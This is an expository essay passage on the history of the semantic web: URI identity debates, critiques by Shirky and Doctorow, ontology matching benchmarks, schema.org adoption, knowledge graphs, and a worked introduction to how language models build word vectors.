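Publishers can also confuse two things by giving them the same name. Suppose the URI `ex:rex` leads to a web page about a dog called Rex. One publisher uses the URI for the page and another uses it for the dog. When their triples are combined, the dog's four legs and the page's last update on Tuesday are recorded as facts about the same thing.

People had argued about this since about 2002, according to Rees (2012), in *Understanding URI Hosting Practice as Support for Documentation Discovery*, a draft written for W3C's Technical Architecture Group. On the ordinary web, a URI referred to the document that a server returned for it. Some semantic web publishers wanted to use the same URI for whatever the document described. In June 2005 the group agreed on a compromise, which Fielding (2005) announced. It made the answer depend on how the server responds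 to a request:

- After a successful response, the URI names an "information resource", meaning something like a page or an image whose essential characteristics fit in a message.
- After a response with code 303, "See Other", which points to a different address, the URI could name anything, including a dog.
- After an error, nobody can tell what kind of thing it names.

Many servers didn't follow the group's rule. In *httpRange-14*, posted to a mailing list for biodiversity data, Rees (2007) pointed out that one server was returning successful responses for URIs meant to name the organisms themselves. Under the rule, those responses implied "that a dog is a document."

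The distinction affects practical matters such as licensing. In *content and descriptions of web resources*, Tennison (2012) notes that a book may be out of copyright while the web page describing it has a restrictive licence. If a program finds a triple that permits free reuse of whatever the URI names, it must determine whether the URI names the book or the page.

But the compromise was awkward to use. A 303 response requires a second request, which adds a delay, and many hosting services didn't let their customers set one up. Publishers could instead add a hash sign and a label to the page's address and use the longer URI for the dog, but some found this unacceptable too. By 2012 Rees knew of nobody who was happy with the arrangement.

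Tennison, a member of the architecture group, observed that most web developers ignored the rule because hardly any software depended on it. She thought the semantic web community kept debating it partly because its members felt obliged to follow standards even when they disagreed with them. This is a serious weakness in the compromise, because a program can infer that `ex:rex` names a page only if it can assume that the server's owner knew the rule and followed it.

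### Brooklyn accents and Nike's kidneys

A statement can have perfectly good identifiers and still hold only in some circumstances. The technology writer Clay Shirky made this central to his attack on the project. Shirky (2003), in *The Semantic Web, Syllogism, and Worldview*, called it "a machine for creating syllogisms", meaning arguments that combine two statements to reach a third. He begins with one that works. Clay Shirky created a certain website, and its creator lives in Brooklyn, so Clay Shirky lives in Brooklyn. Then he changes the premises:

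- The creator of the site lives in Brooklyn.
- People who live in Brooklyn speak with a Brooklyn accent.

If Shirky lives in Brooklyn, and people who live in Brooklyn have a Brooklyn accent, it follows that Shirky has one, which he doesn't. Both statements would pass in conversation, because listeners allow for exceptions to the second. In OWL, an ontology would make Brooklyn residents a subclass of people with the accent, which means every one of them has it. The ontology could instead state that some residents have the accent, which is true, but then nothing follows about Shirky's accent.

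People usually mean something closer to "expect the accent unless you know better". OWL can't express this because extra triples can only rule out interpretations, so anything that was true in all of the original interpretations is still true in the ones that remain. New information can therefore add conclusions or produce a contradiction, but it can't withdraw a conclusion. A program needs a different kind of reasoning to assume an accent and then drop that assumption when given evidence of how Shirky speaks.

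Shirky rejects the reply that the Brooklyn example is just bad data. "People who live in France speak French" has the same form, and most people would accept it despite the exceptions. He is right that nobody can pick out the generalisations by their grammar, and the Brooklyn example stands.

Shirky's Nike example depends on an invalid inference. He starts from the statements that US citizens are people, that the First Amendment covers the rights of US citizens, and that the First Amendment protects Nike. He concludes that Nike is a person, which is true in First Amendment law, and adds that a program with access to a medical database could then infer that Nike has kidneys. But a reasoner wouldn't draw the first conclusion from these statements, because the First Amendment could also protect things that aren't citizens. Similarly, if vets treat dogs and a vet treats Tom, Tom could still be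 a cat.

An ontology could easily lead a computer to conclude that Nike has kidneys. A lawyer might use RDF Schema to declare that whatever the First Amendment protects is a person, meaning a legal person. A reasoner would then infer that Nike is a person. If a medical database used the same URI for human beings and stated that every person has kidneys, the reasoner would also infer that Nike has them. Separate URIs for legal persons and human beings would prevent this, so the example is an argument for using URIs carefully. But both publishers would have to notice that "person" has two senses, and Piantadosi and Kidd's work suggests that people rarely notice such differences.

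Shirky also lists four statements about Count Dracula: he is a vampire, he lives in Transylvania, Transylvania is part of Romania, and vampires aren't real. He claims that the only non-contradictory conclusion is that Romania isn't real. That doesn't follow either, since the statements allow an imaginary count to live in a real place. But a program that used these triples to list the residents of Romania would include Dracula, because the triple about his home has no slot for the qualifier "in the novel".

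### What Shirky's critics defended

Paul Ford, a writer and programmer, replied on his website Ftrain in *A Response to Clay Shirky's “The Semantic Web, Syllogism, and Worldview”*. He sympathised with Shirky's irritation at the grander claims but thought most of the essay attacked straw men. He was right that OWL reasoners don't use syllogisms, but that doesn't answer Shirky's Brooklyn example, because any method that finds everything the premises entail will still infer the accent.

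Ford's better argument is that shared identifiers can connect related information. In his account of Amazon's database, James Joyce the author and James Joyce the subject of a biography are two unrelated entries. If Joyce has a single URI, one query can find both the books he wrote and the books about him. A friend of Ford's had a ready-made ontology of countries and regions. If he and Ford both used it, they could merge their websites and get a page about Italy with links to everything either had written about the country.

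Modest rules are also useful. Ford imagines a database of news events with a rule that whatever happens in a country also happens in the region containing it. A program could then find every event involving a US president and the Middle East, even if the reports mentioned only Iraq or Israel. This works because the rule has no exceptions that matter for a news index. A similar rule for capital cities would fail, because it would wrongly imply that Baghdad is the capital of the Middle East.

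Shirky asked how a program could know whether "John Smith" in one database is "John Q. Smith" in another. Ford answers that URIs were designed for this. They do distinguish two John Smiths once someone has given each his own URI. But if two firms have made separate lists, someone must still decide which entries match, and the millions of wrong sameAs links show that such matches can be mistaken.

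Brickley (2003), writing from a W3C address, thought the community should make clear that getting data onto the web was the real goal and that rules were "the icing on the cake". That is a much more modest goal than building agents like Pete and Lucy's, which needed more than published data.

Shirky had approvingly quoted a 1987 critique of logic-based artificial intelligence by Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale. "I half-agree with him," McDermott (2003) wrote of Shirky. He thought that Shirky underestimated the need for deductive rules in jobs such as converting one type of data into another, but that many people working on the semantic web expected too much from deduction in areas like contractual obligations. He cited their long argument over whether a program may treat a failure to prove something as evidence that it is false. Rules that allow this can express "unless you know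 better", and McDermott regarded them as a way of escaping deduction.

McDermott also argued that computation matters more than deduction. Tax software works out what someone owes without producing a proof, and a vision program can conclude that a person is in the room although nothing entails it. People treat these outputs as conclusions because they trust the procedure. His position fits the examples best. Ford's Joyce query and news index work because their premises have almost no exceptions, while Shirky's inference about an accent fails because its premises do not hold as reliably.

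### Categories with a point of view

Some differences between ontologies come from real disagreement about which distinctions matter. Shirky gives two examples from libraries. The first category in the Soviet cataloguing system was "Works of the classical authors of Marxism-Leninism." Melvil Dewey, whose decimal system many libraries use, put all the books on non-Christian religions into a single category at the end of the religion section.

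A mapping between such schemes can be accurate and still lose information. Suppose another library has separate classes for Islam and Buddhism. Both can be subclasses of Dewey's category, so a program can move books into his scheme. It can't use that category alone to sort them back into the two classes, because Dewey's scheme, as Shirky describes it, doesn't record the distinction.

When Shirky wrote, the biologists who would have to define a gene were still arguing about what one is, and several standards for describing genetic information competed. He thought the standards differed because the scientists disagreed, and that they had to agree before there could be a standard. Sharing a definition is easier in the case of Ford's geography ontology, because most people don't need their own list of countries and are happy to borrow one, at least until they reach a disputed territory. Shirky's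 summary is that a narrow group can agree on much more than a broad one.

### Matching ontologies by program

When publishers won't use the same ontology, a program can try to match the ones they have. A matcher takes two ontologies and proposes correspondences, for example that "zip code" in one means the same as "postal code" in the other. Matchers compare labels, synonyms and neighbouring classes, and sometimes use a reasoner to reject proposals that lead to contradictions. Some newer ones use a language model to judge difficult pairs.

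The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative, or OAEI, runs regular campaigns in which different matchers tackle the same tasks. It compares their proposals with a reference list of correct matches. Precision $P$ is the share of a matcher's proposals that are on the list, and recall $R$ is the share of the list that it found. The F-measure combines them:

$$F = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Suppose the list has ten matches, and the two ontologies use identical labels for six of them. A program that only looks for identical labels finds those six. Its precision is 1, its recall is 0.6 and its F-measure is 0.75, although it has solved none of the difficult cases. This is a concern for one of the longest-running tasks, which pairs an ontology of adult mouse anatomy with the part of a medical thesaurus that covers human anatomy. OAEI's *Anatomy* (2025) warns that simple string comparison finds many of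 the matches. In its results for that task, OAEI (2025) also reports "recall+", which counts only matches whose labels differ, so the label-matching program would score zero on it.

Even a correct match between two terms can lead to false conclusions. Linking the mouse heart to the human heart helps a researcher search both sets of records. But if someone writes the link into an ontology as an equivalence between classes, it implies that every mouse heart is a human heart.

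Systems built on language models have been entered in the campaigns, with mixed results. Matcha, which uses language models, had the best overall F-measure in OAEI for complex matches, where a term in one ontology corresponds to a combination of terms in the other. The organisers suggest that this may be because it proposed a larger number of simple matches than its rivals. CANARD, an older system, scored nearly as well with less computation. CMatch was precise but missed many matches.

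Another task uses data on how genes affect people's response to drugs. Each item to match is a statement with several parts, such as a drug and a genetic factor. OAEI (2025) reports that three matchers failed with runtime errors. Versions of LogMap, an established system, matched some individual drugs and genetic factors but no complete statements. The organisers attribute this to the statements having no labels, which suggests that LogMap still depends heavily on words that people chose.

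It's also hard to compare the new systems fairly. In *Agent-OM Results for OAEI 2025*, Qiang, Wang and Taylor (2025) report entering their matcher, Agent-OM, in eight tasks, with one version built on commercial language models and a cheaper one on open-source models. OAEI (2025) couldn't run Agent-OM itself for a task using ontologies about academic conferences, so it scored matches that the system's developers supplied. OAEI's *Bio-ML Track* (2025) accepts some results "based on trust". OAEI (2026) plans to run nearly all of the next evaluation on a common platform, and will report the results at a workshop of the 2026 International Semantic Web Conference.

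Better scores would show that programs can reproduce matches experts already accept, but biologists who disagree about what a gene is have no list of accepted matches.

### Conditions, operations and coverage

*Semantic Knowledge Technologies* (Zappa, 2026), a single-author September preprint, offers a technical explanation for these problems. It argues that the semantic web's standards would not have produced capable machines even if they had been widely adopted, because they recorded what is true but left out the conditions under which it is true, the operations a program can perform on it, and how much of a subject the data covers. Zappa accepts the usual explanation for the semantic web's failure, that annotation took too much work and offered publishers too little, only as a reason for slow adoption.

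Zappa's example of a missing condition comes from biochemistry. Cells attach sugar chains called glycans to many proteins, at particular positions. A database can record such a position as a bare triple:

```
uniprot:P02724   hasGlycosylationSite   62
```

Suppose two databases list different glycans at position 62. The entries may contradict each other if they describe the same tissue in the same organism, but both may be right if they describe different tissues. The bare triples look the same in either case.

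The proposed repair uses RDF 1.2's triples about triples. A publisher gives the claim its own name, connects the name to the triple with `rdf:reifies`, and adds the conditions. With made-up glycans and tissues, the two reports could look like this:

```
ex:claim1   rdf:reifies   <<( uniprot:P02724  ex:glycanAt62  ex:glycanA )>>
ex:claim1   ex:tissue     ex:liver

ex:claim2   rdf:reifies   <<( uniprot:P02724  ex:glycanAt62  ex:glycanB )>>
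ex:claim2   ex:tissue     ex:blood
```

A program can now detect that the tissues differ. Zappa would also record the organism, the method, the source, the kind of evidence and whether anyone has since retracted the claim. Older software can get a similar result with named graphs, which give a set of triples a URI so that other triples can describe it.

The same pattern could mark Dracula's address as fiction. But RDF 1.2 only provides somewhere to put the condition. The triple inside the brackets isn't asserted, so a reasoner draws no conclusions about the protein from it until someone decides when to accept the claim. The standard also doesn't specify which conditions matter, such as that tissue matters when comparing glycans and the day of the week doesn't. Shirky had predicted that if programs had to check each statement against others that gave its context, those would need context too,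 and the system would collapse under its own size. Zappa proposes avoiding a general theory of context and choosing a short list of conditions for each kind of claim in each field. No such list exists yet, and Zappa names a bad choice of conditions as the main way this part of the plan could fail.

Written definitions also leave out operations. A program that holds a triple about a glycan's structure can match the structure's name, but nothing in RDF or OWL connects that name to software that can compare two structures or convert one notation to another. Zappa proposes that vocabularies list such operations for each term, adding one only when a particular task needs it, because earlier languages for describing web services in detail, such as OWL-S, found few users.

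Coverage matters because, under the open-world assumption, a program can conclude nothing from a missing triple. Zappa proposes that database maintainers declare which parts of a database are complete, and for what population. A program could then reject questions outside those parts and report which part is missing. It is an open question how finely maintainers would have to divide a database for this to work.

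The preprint presents a research agenda and reports no experiments. Zappa concedes that most of the ingredients already exist, including nanopublications, which package a scientific claim with its source. Zappa's new argument is that machines need all of them together. Zappa writes that a system would refute this argument if it had no external store of claims but could reliably check, connect and derive statements, act on them, and refuse questions beyond its knowledge.

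## Why few people annotated the web and what survived of the plan

A definition that experts agree on doesn't help a program until publishers use it on their pages. The 2001 article left this work to ordinary publishers. In its example, the office manager at the Hartman and Strauss Physio Clinic annotates the clinic's website so that an agent can find out that Dr. Hartman works there on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, and how to ask the booking script for free appointments. Although none of this would need artificial intelligence on the scale of the computer Hal in the film *2001*, according to Berners-Lee and colleagues, the office manager would need a reason to do the work.

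### Who pays for annotation and who gains

The clinic's staff have to spend time learning the software and then updating the data whenever the doctors' hours change. Patients benefit because their agents save them phone calls, and companies that make agents get a product to sell. The clinic benefits only if agents bring it patients it wouldn't otherwise have had.

Some invented numbers show how this can prevent annotation from ever starting. Suppose annotation costs a clinic £600 a year and each extra patient is worth £30. If every other clinic in the city has annotated its pages and most patients book through agents, a clinic without annotations might miss out on 50 patients a year, worth £1,500. If no other clinic has annotated its pages, nobody has a useful agent, and annotation earns nothing. Write $s$ for the share of other clinics that annotate, $B(s)$ for the yearly benefit to one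 more clinic, and $c$ for its yearly cost. Annotation pays when

$$B(s) > c$$

Here $B(1)$ is £1,500 and $c$ is £600, so nobody would want to stop once everyone had started. But $B(0)$ is zero, so nobody wants to go first. Programmers also have little reason to go first, because few patients want an agent that can book only one clinic. Berners-Lee and colleagues expected agents to become exponentially more effective as machine-readable content and services multiplied. They may be right, but that gives the first clinic no reason to begin.

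Hogan, in *The Semantic Web: Two Decades On*, argues for and against ten common criticisms of the project, and describes this one as a chicken-and-egg problem. After 2006, supporters of "linked data", meaning RDF datasets that refer to each other's URIs, temporarily overcame it by persuading many organisations to publish first, with the implicit promise that applications would follow and make this worthwhile. The applications didn't follow, and many of the datasets went offline. Hogan cites a 2013 estimate that about 29% of 427 public SPARQL services had disappeared. Websites funded by advertising have a further reason not to publish data, since programs can read it without anyone seeing the adverts.

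### Doctorow's case against metadata

Even with a good reason to annotate, people may do it badly. Doctorow (2001), in *Metacrap*, gave seven reasons why a web of reliable metadata, or data about data, was "a pipe-dream". One is that sellers lie because attention is worth money to them. Another is that people are lazy. Among ten random MP3 files from the file-sharing service Napster, at least one will probably lack a title or artist, although one click would fill them in. A third is that people are careless even when care would earn them more money. A search for "plam" on eBay turned up nine listings for "Plam Pilots", a misspelling of the Palm Pilot handheld computer that hid the listings from most buyers and lowered the price.

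Honest people can also be poor observers of themselves. When the ratings company Nielsen asked families to log their viewing, the logs were heavily skewed towards *Masterpiece Theater* and *Sesame Street*. Boxes that recorded what was actually on showed less flattering viewing habits.

Doctorow's remaining objections concern the categories themselves. A manufacturer of small, environmentally friendly washing machines would put energy consumption at the top of the hierarchy, while a manufacturer of glitzy ones would start with colour. Each would also push for measures on which its own machines score well. Finally, he argues that reasonable people can go on describing the same thing differently forever.

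These objections don't apply equally to everything the clinic might publish. The manager knows the opening hours and has little to gain by lying about them, but might well exaggerate how good the physiotherapists are. The eBay example is also weaker than it sounds, because Doctorow doesn't say how many sellers spelled "Palm" correctly. If there were thousands of listings, nine misspelled ones would inconvenience those sellers, but buyers could still find plenty of Palm Pilots.

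The programmer Aaron Swartz thought Doctorow was "attacking a strawman" because, he said, nobody had expected metadata on the web to be thoroughly accurate, as Two-Bit History, a blog about the history of computing, reported in 2018. Swartz blamed the standards committees, which put enormous effort into formal specifications before there were any applications to standardise. But Doctorow's argument had a precedent in search engines, which stopped using the keywords in a page's hidden "meta" tag because unscrupulous publishers added words unrelated to the page.

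Doctorow preferred metadata that people produce without intending to, such as the links between web pages, which Google counted to judge how important a page was. Counting links helps only until people notice that the search engine is doing it. By 2006, Google was dealing every day with people who tried to manipulate its rankings.

### Norvig questions Berners-Lee

Peter Norvig, who ran search at Google, described that daily work. In July 2006 he was the first to speak after Berners-Lee's keynote at an artificial intelligence conference in Boston. According to a press report that Shi (2006) forwarded to a W3C mailing list, Norvig said the first obstacle was the general public's incompetence. Google dealt with millions of webmasters who "can't configure a server, can't write HTML", and RDF would be harder. The second was competition, because a market leader has little reason to adopt a standard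 that helps its rivals. The third was deception, which he feared would become easier if fewer people looked at the data.

CNN Money's *Google executive clashes with inventor of the Web* (2006) presented this as a rejection of the whole idea. The blog post *Berners-Lee vs. Norvig* (2006) treated it as a list of serious open questions about usability, spam and the business model, and its author hadn't seen convincing answers to them either. The blog post is closer to what Norvig said, since he began by saying he wasn't against the semantic web.

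Montfort, who was in the audience, recalls Berners-Lee replying that people weren't supposed to write RDF by hand (*Google's Norvig Questions Berners-Lee on the Semantic Web*, 2006). Berners-Lee said most of the data was already in databases, and simple scripts could translate it. This answers much of the objection about incompetence, and most annotation today does come from software. But somebody still has to specify what each column means. If the firm in the clown story had used a script to publish its "address" column as visiting addresses, the script would have mislabeled every post office box in the column.

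Berners-Lee used booksellers to illustrate the effect of competition. One shop lists its titles online, others follow, and then they add prices and even stock levels because customers find it convenient and competitors already do it. He responded to concerns about deception by saying that the semantic web would identify who had published a statement and why a program should trust them. This helps with forgeries, but spammers can still publish spam under their own signatures.

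Montfort suspected instead that publishing data put people off because it is no fun compared with writing for people. Berners-Lee had closed by encouraging everyone to contribute data in RDF, but Montfort noted that he was typing a blog post instead.

### The schema.org bargain

In June 2011, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched schema.org, a shared vocabulary for things that web pages often describe, such as products, reviews and businesses. The Russian search company Yandex joined that November. A publisher who adds schema.org terms to a page produces structured data, machine-readable annotations inside an ordinary web page. For the clinic, these could amount to a few triples:

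```
ex:clinic   rdf:type                        schema:MedicalClinic
ex:clinic   schema:name                     "Hartman and Strauss Physio Clinic"
ex:clinic   schema:telephone                "555-0118"
ex:clinic   schema:isAcceptingNewPatients   true
```

In return, a search engine may show a "rich snippet", a listing with extras such as a picture, a price or a star rating. These extras draw attention and attract more clicks, but structured data doesn't directly raise a page's position in the results.

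A search engine already has users, so the first shop to mark up its products can benefit at once. In the notation above, $B(0)$ is no longer zero. The shop also knows what the data is for, which publishers of linked data often didn't.

Annotating pages also became easier. Many publishers write schema.org data in JSON-LD, a version of RDF in a format that web developers already knew. According to Two-Bit History, the group that designed JSON-LD made a special effort to keep references to RDF out of its specification, so people can use it without hearing of a triple. With Facebook's Open Graph, publishers similarly add just a few tags so that a link to their page shows the right title and picture when someone shares it.

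### How much markup there is and what it describes

Web Data Commons, a project at the University of Mannheim, regularly extracts structured data from a public archive of web pages. Brinkmann (2025) reported that about half of the 2.4 billion pages covered by its October 2024 data contained structured data, compared with 5.7% in 2010. Two later surveys use different samples. HTTP Archive's *SEO* (2025), the search engine optimisation chapter of the yearly Web Almanac, gives separate figures for home pages, and W3Techs' *Structured Data Formats* (2026) counts whole websites.

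| Survey | Date | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brinkmann | October 2024 | Pages with structured data | 51% |
| Brinkmann | October 2024 | Websites with structured data | 44% |
| HTTP Archive | 2025 | Home pages with structured data | 50% |
| HTTP Archive | 2025 | Home pages with JSON-LD | 43% |
| W3Techs | February 2026 | Websites with JSON-LD | 53% |
| W3Techs | February 2026 | Websites with Open Graph | 70% |

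The W3Techs figure for JSON-LD has doubled since September 2019, when Hogan found it at 26.5%. However, the surveys count slightly different things. HTTP Archive's *Structured Data* warns that Facebook's tags also count as RDFa, an older way to embed RDF in pages, and that samples dominated by home pages tend to miss products and articles.

Much of this markup has little to do with what a page is about. In June 2026, schema.org released its first usage statistics, drawn from Google's crawl of the web. PPC Land's *Google and Schema.org finally show how the web uses structured data* (2026) reports that only 12 of the 958 types appeared on more than 10 million domains, and 485 appeared on fewer than 1,000. Most of the top 12 describe site layout, such as the navigation trail or search box. Publishing software and plugins generate these automatically, so the figures partly reflect WordPress's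 default settings.

Publishers have also added more useful data. According to Brinkmann, the number of websites that mark up products grew from 581,000 in 2017 to 3.3 million in 2024, and the number that mark up local businesses grew from 231,000 to 1.5 million. Of the sites that mark up local businesses, 77% give a telephone number, up from 64% five years earlier.

Automation has produced errors of its own. Google removed a search box from its results in November 2024, but HTTP Archive found that the two types that together supplied it, WebSite and SearchAction, were still the most popular on home pages. WebSite was also the third most popular type on inner pages, although Google intends it for home pages, probably because templates copy the same markup onto every page. In an earlier study, Hogan and colleagues looked for logical contradictions in 4 million RDF documents and found 301,000,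 of which about 294,000 involved datatypes.

These figures don't measure how much of the markup is false. A clinic that marks up last year's opening hours on its website still counts as an adopter, and a reasoner would not detect the error.

Similar problems have appeared with llms.txt, a recent proposal for a file that gives language models a simplified version of a website. Common Crawl (2026) analysed 584,107 of these files. Plugins had produced two thirds of them, and only half of the files followed the structure in the specification. A few contained prompt injections, which are instructions meant to manipulate a language model that reads them. Doctorow's complaints about carelessness and lying still apply when annotation takes almost no effort.

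### Wikidata and knowledge graphs

Another way to get facts into a form that programs can use is to collect them in one place. Wikidata, a sister project of Wikipedia that started in 2012, lets volunteers edit a shared database of facts much as they edit encyclopedia articles. By about 2020 it had over 66 million items and more than 20,000 active editors. Hogan reports that its SPARQL service received over 3.8 million queries a day in early 2018. Wikipedia and its sister projects use the data, so a volunteer's correction is useful even if nobody builds a new application for it.

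DBpedia avoids manual annotation altogether, because a program extracts its triples from Wikipedia articles. It described 4.58 million entities in 2018, according to Two-Bit History, and IBM used it as a source for Watson, the system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*

Large companies build similar collections for themselves and call them knowledge graphs. Google launched its Knowledge Graph in 2012 and uses it for the boxes of facts beside search results. A search for Kofi Annan, for example, brings up a box that links to his wife, Nane Maria Annan. Microsoft, Facebook and eBay have knowledge graphs too. Within a company the incentive problem largely disappears, because the business that pays for the data also profits from it. Disagreements over definitions are also easier to handle, because a manager can settle them. But most of these graphs aren't open, so an outside agent can't simply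 combine them.

### Three explanations for the stall

The agents described in the 2001 article needed publishers willing to annotate, annotations that contained the information a task required, and software that could use them. People have blamed the semantic web's stall on the lack of each of these. These explanations imply different outcomes once a search engine rewards annotation.

| Explanation | What held agents back | What should follow once annotation pays |
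|---|---|---|
| Poor incentives | Too few pages had annotations | Annotation spreads, and general-purpose agents follow |
| Missing content | Annotations left out things that agents need | Annotation spreads, but agents can do only what the data covers |
| Weak agents | Programs couldn't plan with unfamiliar data and services | Annotation spreads, but only programs written for particular kinds of data use it |

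Annotation spread, as all three predict, but general-purpose agents didn't follow in the decade after schema.org appeared. Two-Bit History notes that in 2018, Apple's assistant Siri could use only the web services that Apple's engineers had connected to it by hand. A physiotherapist couldn't advertise to Siri from a website and had to enter the practice's details into Google or Yelp instead. So poor incentives can explain why annotations were scarce, but fixing those incentives for half the web didn't produce the agents.

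A defender of the incentive explanation could reply that search companies reward schema.org markup only for information they want to display, so a shop has a reason to publish its prices but a clinic has none to publish its free appointments. The usage statistics support this. PPC Land reports that the general LocalBusiness type appears on between 1 and 10 million domains, while MedicalClinic and Physician each appear on between 10,000 and 100,000. Most of the detailed medical properties are on fewer than 1,000. Clinic timetables that agents can read are still rare, and nobody has really tested what would happen if they were common.

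The same gap fits the second explanation. Zappa's argument that the standards omitted conditions, operations and coverage is a version of it. A telephone number, for instance, doesn't give a program the steps for making a booking. SearchAction is a modest counterexample because it does describe an operation, sending a query to a site's own search function. It's on more than 10 million domains, and its main use was the search box that Google has now removed. Searching one site is a very simple operation, so this isn't strong evidence, but it does show that programs may not use a description of what they could do even when it is widely published.

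Even complete data would have left a lot for the agent to work out. A search engine's programmers can write separate code for each kind of data, for example to draw stars when a page includes a rating. Lucy's agent had to choose among services it had never used, combine them, and decide what made a plan acceptable. Berners-Lee and colleagues recognised part of this difficulty and expected that some agents would need artificial intelligence techniques to assemble complicated chains of services on demand.

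Software agents had already disappointed people by then. In *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025) quote a researcher who warned in 1996 that information businesses that didn't invest in agents might be committing "commercial hara-kiri". Three years later, that researcher co-wrote an article admitting that expectations had been too high. This may show that the agents were too weak, but the semantic web's supporters could equally say that the agents had no data they could read, and that their project was meant to supply it.

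More recent events make the third explanation the strongest. Agents that can attempt a variety of errands on unfamiliar websites arrived with language models, which can read pages written for people. These agents didn't need clinics to publish appointment data in RDF or anyone to agree on a list of conditions. So general-purpose agents required more capable software, not better annotations. Annotations may still make such agents more reliable or cheaper to run. HTTP Archive reports that Microsoft has confirmed using schema.org markup to help Bing's models tell products, reviews and expert articles apart.

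People in the field had mostly blamed problems other than weak agents. In May 2019, Hogan sent a questionnaire to W3C's semantic web mailing list and received 113 responses, mainly from people with strong expertise. 83 out of 112 respondents agreed that the semantic web lacked usable tools, and 74 out of 113 agreed that there were too few incentives to adopt it. Respondents were almost evenly split on whether it depended too much on agreement about ontologies, with 44 agreeing and 47 disagreeing. Weak agents weren't among the ten criticisms listed, so the survey can't show how many respondents would have chosen that explanation.

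### Whether the project failed

The semantic web has done well by the measure of adopted standards. JSON-LD is on about half of all websites, Wikidata publishes its contents in RDF, and hospitals use the clinical terminology SNOMED CT. Hogan asked his respondents for success stories, and the 90 who replied mentioned schema.org 32 times, and Wikidata and knowledge graphs 24 times each.

The 2001 article promised more than this. In a questionnaire, Hogan summarised its story of the agent that books medical treatment and asked how far people had realised that vision, on a scale from 1 to 5. Of the 112 who answered, 60 chose 1 or 2, and nobody chose 5. Hogan warns that his sample is probably biased in favour of the semantic web. Respondents were more hopeful about the technology than about the original story, and 76 expected the technology to play a significant or key role on the future web.

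Hogan thinks the vision still merits "patient pursuit" and that even partly realising it would be valuable. He thinks critics are sometimes harsh because they compare the semantic web with the web itself, a comparison that makes almost any technology look small. Pascal Hitzler's 2021 review is similarly broad, covering the growth of the standards and their use in knowledge graphs and data integration. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen complain that such reviews don't focus on research into agents. They also examined 16 illustrated histories of artificial intelligence and found that none presented the semantic web or software agents as a boom. Both accounts can be fair, since the work produced useful tools for merging databases but didn't produce Lucy's agent.

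The most successful parts also gave up the decentralisation that the semantic web's designers had wanted. Four search companies founded and sponsored schema.org, Wikidata keeps its facts in a single database, and a single owner controls each knowledge graph. Hogan presents the argument that decentralisation is inefficient, for example because a query across several sites is often orders of magnitude slower than one on a local copy. He also presents the opposing argument, that its benefits in protecting privacy and countering monopolies will matter more as the technical drawbacks shrink.

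Hogan's respondents most firmly rejected the criticism that machine learning would make the semantic web redundant before it could take off. Seventeen agreed and 73 disagreed. Hogan argues that software could do the 2001 tasks on ordinary, unannotated pages only with a general form of artificial intelligence "as yet without precedent", citing a competition to build knowledge bases from English text in which F-measures had reached only 0.58, up from 0.48 a year earlier.

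## How language models learn meaning from text and where their concepts differ from ours

Agents that can now use unfamiliar websites rely on language models, which learn from unannotated text. These models represent words as lists of numbers instead of names with written definitions. Researchers disagree about whether the numbers capture meaning, but they can measure how closely a model's concepts match people's.

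### From counting words to vectors

A language model's basic task is to predict a plausible continuation of a text. Gómez-Rodríguez (2025), in *Grandes modelos de lenguaje*, explains this with a much older method that only requires counting. In a Spanish corpus of a million words, the pair "unidos de" (as in "Estados Unidos de") occurs 13 times. The next word is "Norteamérica" 7 times, "América" 5 times and "trabajar" ("to work") once. A program that has just written "unidos de" should therefore choose "Norteamérica" next with a probability of 7/13, or about 54%. It can generate text of any length by repeatedly drawing the next word at random according to such probabilities.

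Counting fails when a sequence doesn't appear in the corpus, and counts for "invoice" don't help with "bill". Neural networks reduce both problems by giving every word a vector, which is a list of numbers. Real models mostly work with pieces of words, but the process is easier to follow with whole ones:

1. Each word gets a starting vector from a table. This vector, called a static embedding, is the same wherever the word appears, and its numbers are random before training.
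2. The network's layers mix in information from the surrounding words. The result is a contextual embedding, which depends on the sentence.
3. The network uses the latest word's contextual vector to score every word in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next word.
4. During training, an algorithm checks which word actually came next and slightly adjusts all the numbers, including those in the table, to make that word more probable.

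OLMo-7B, a model used in one of the experiments below, was trained this way on about 2.5 trillion word pieces. If the same words tend to follow "invoice" and "bill", similar adjustments reduce the prediction error for both, so their vectors become similar.

### "Address" in two contexts

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose each vector has only two numbers, the first high for words about payments and the second high for words about going places. In the table of starting vectors, "address" is (2, 2), "invoice" is (6, 0) and "visit" is (0, 6). The network has one layer, which averages the vector for "address" with that of the important word before it.

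| Earlier word | Average | Vector for "address" |
|---|---|---|
| invoice | (2, 2) and (6, 0) | (4, 1) |
| visit | (2, 2) and (0, 6) | (1, 4) |

A common way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For the two uses of "address", with vectors (4, 1) for the invoice address and (1, 4) for the visit address, it is (4 × 1 + 1 × 4) / 17, or about 0.47. If "payment" has the vector (5, 1), its similarity is almost 1 with the invoice address and 0.43 with the visit address.

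The network now predicts the next word. Write $h$ for the contextual vector and $u_w$ for the vector that the network uses to score word $w$. The probability of $w$ is

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{h \cdot u_w}}{\sum_v e^{h \cdot u_v}}$$

where the sum covers every word in the vocabulary. Ignoring grammar, suppose that only "box" and "door" could come next, and that their scoring vectors are (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). After the invoice address the scores are 2 and 0.5, so "box" has a probability of 82% and "door" 18%. After the visit address the percentages are reversed. The training error is $-\ln p$ for the word that actually came next, so after the invoice address it is 0.2 if the text continues with "box" and 1.7 if it continues with "door". The network needs different vectors for the two uses of "address" to keep this error low in both contexts, although nobody has told it that the word has two uses.

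A real model often uses vectors with thousands of numbers, few of which have such neat interpretations. It also has dozens of layers and learns how much weight to give each neighbouring word.

### What vectors gain and lose

In the clown example, a person had to write down how the two kinds of address were related. With vectors, a program can roughly work out the relationship without that step, since (4, 1) and (1, 4) are related but clearly different. Vectors also allow degrees, which suits categories with fuzzy edges.

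Another advantage of vectors is that similarity fades along a chain. Suppose three vectors point at 0°, 40° and 80°. Each neighbouring pair has a cosine of 0.77, but the first and last have a cosine of only 0.17. If publishers had linked the same three items with `owl:sameAs`, the first and last would count as identical. Chains of such links put Dublin in the same group as Coca-Cola.

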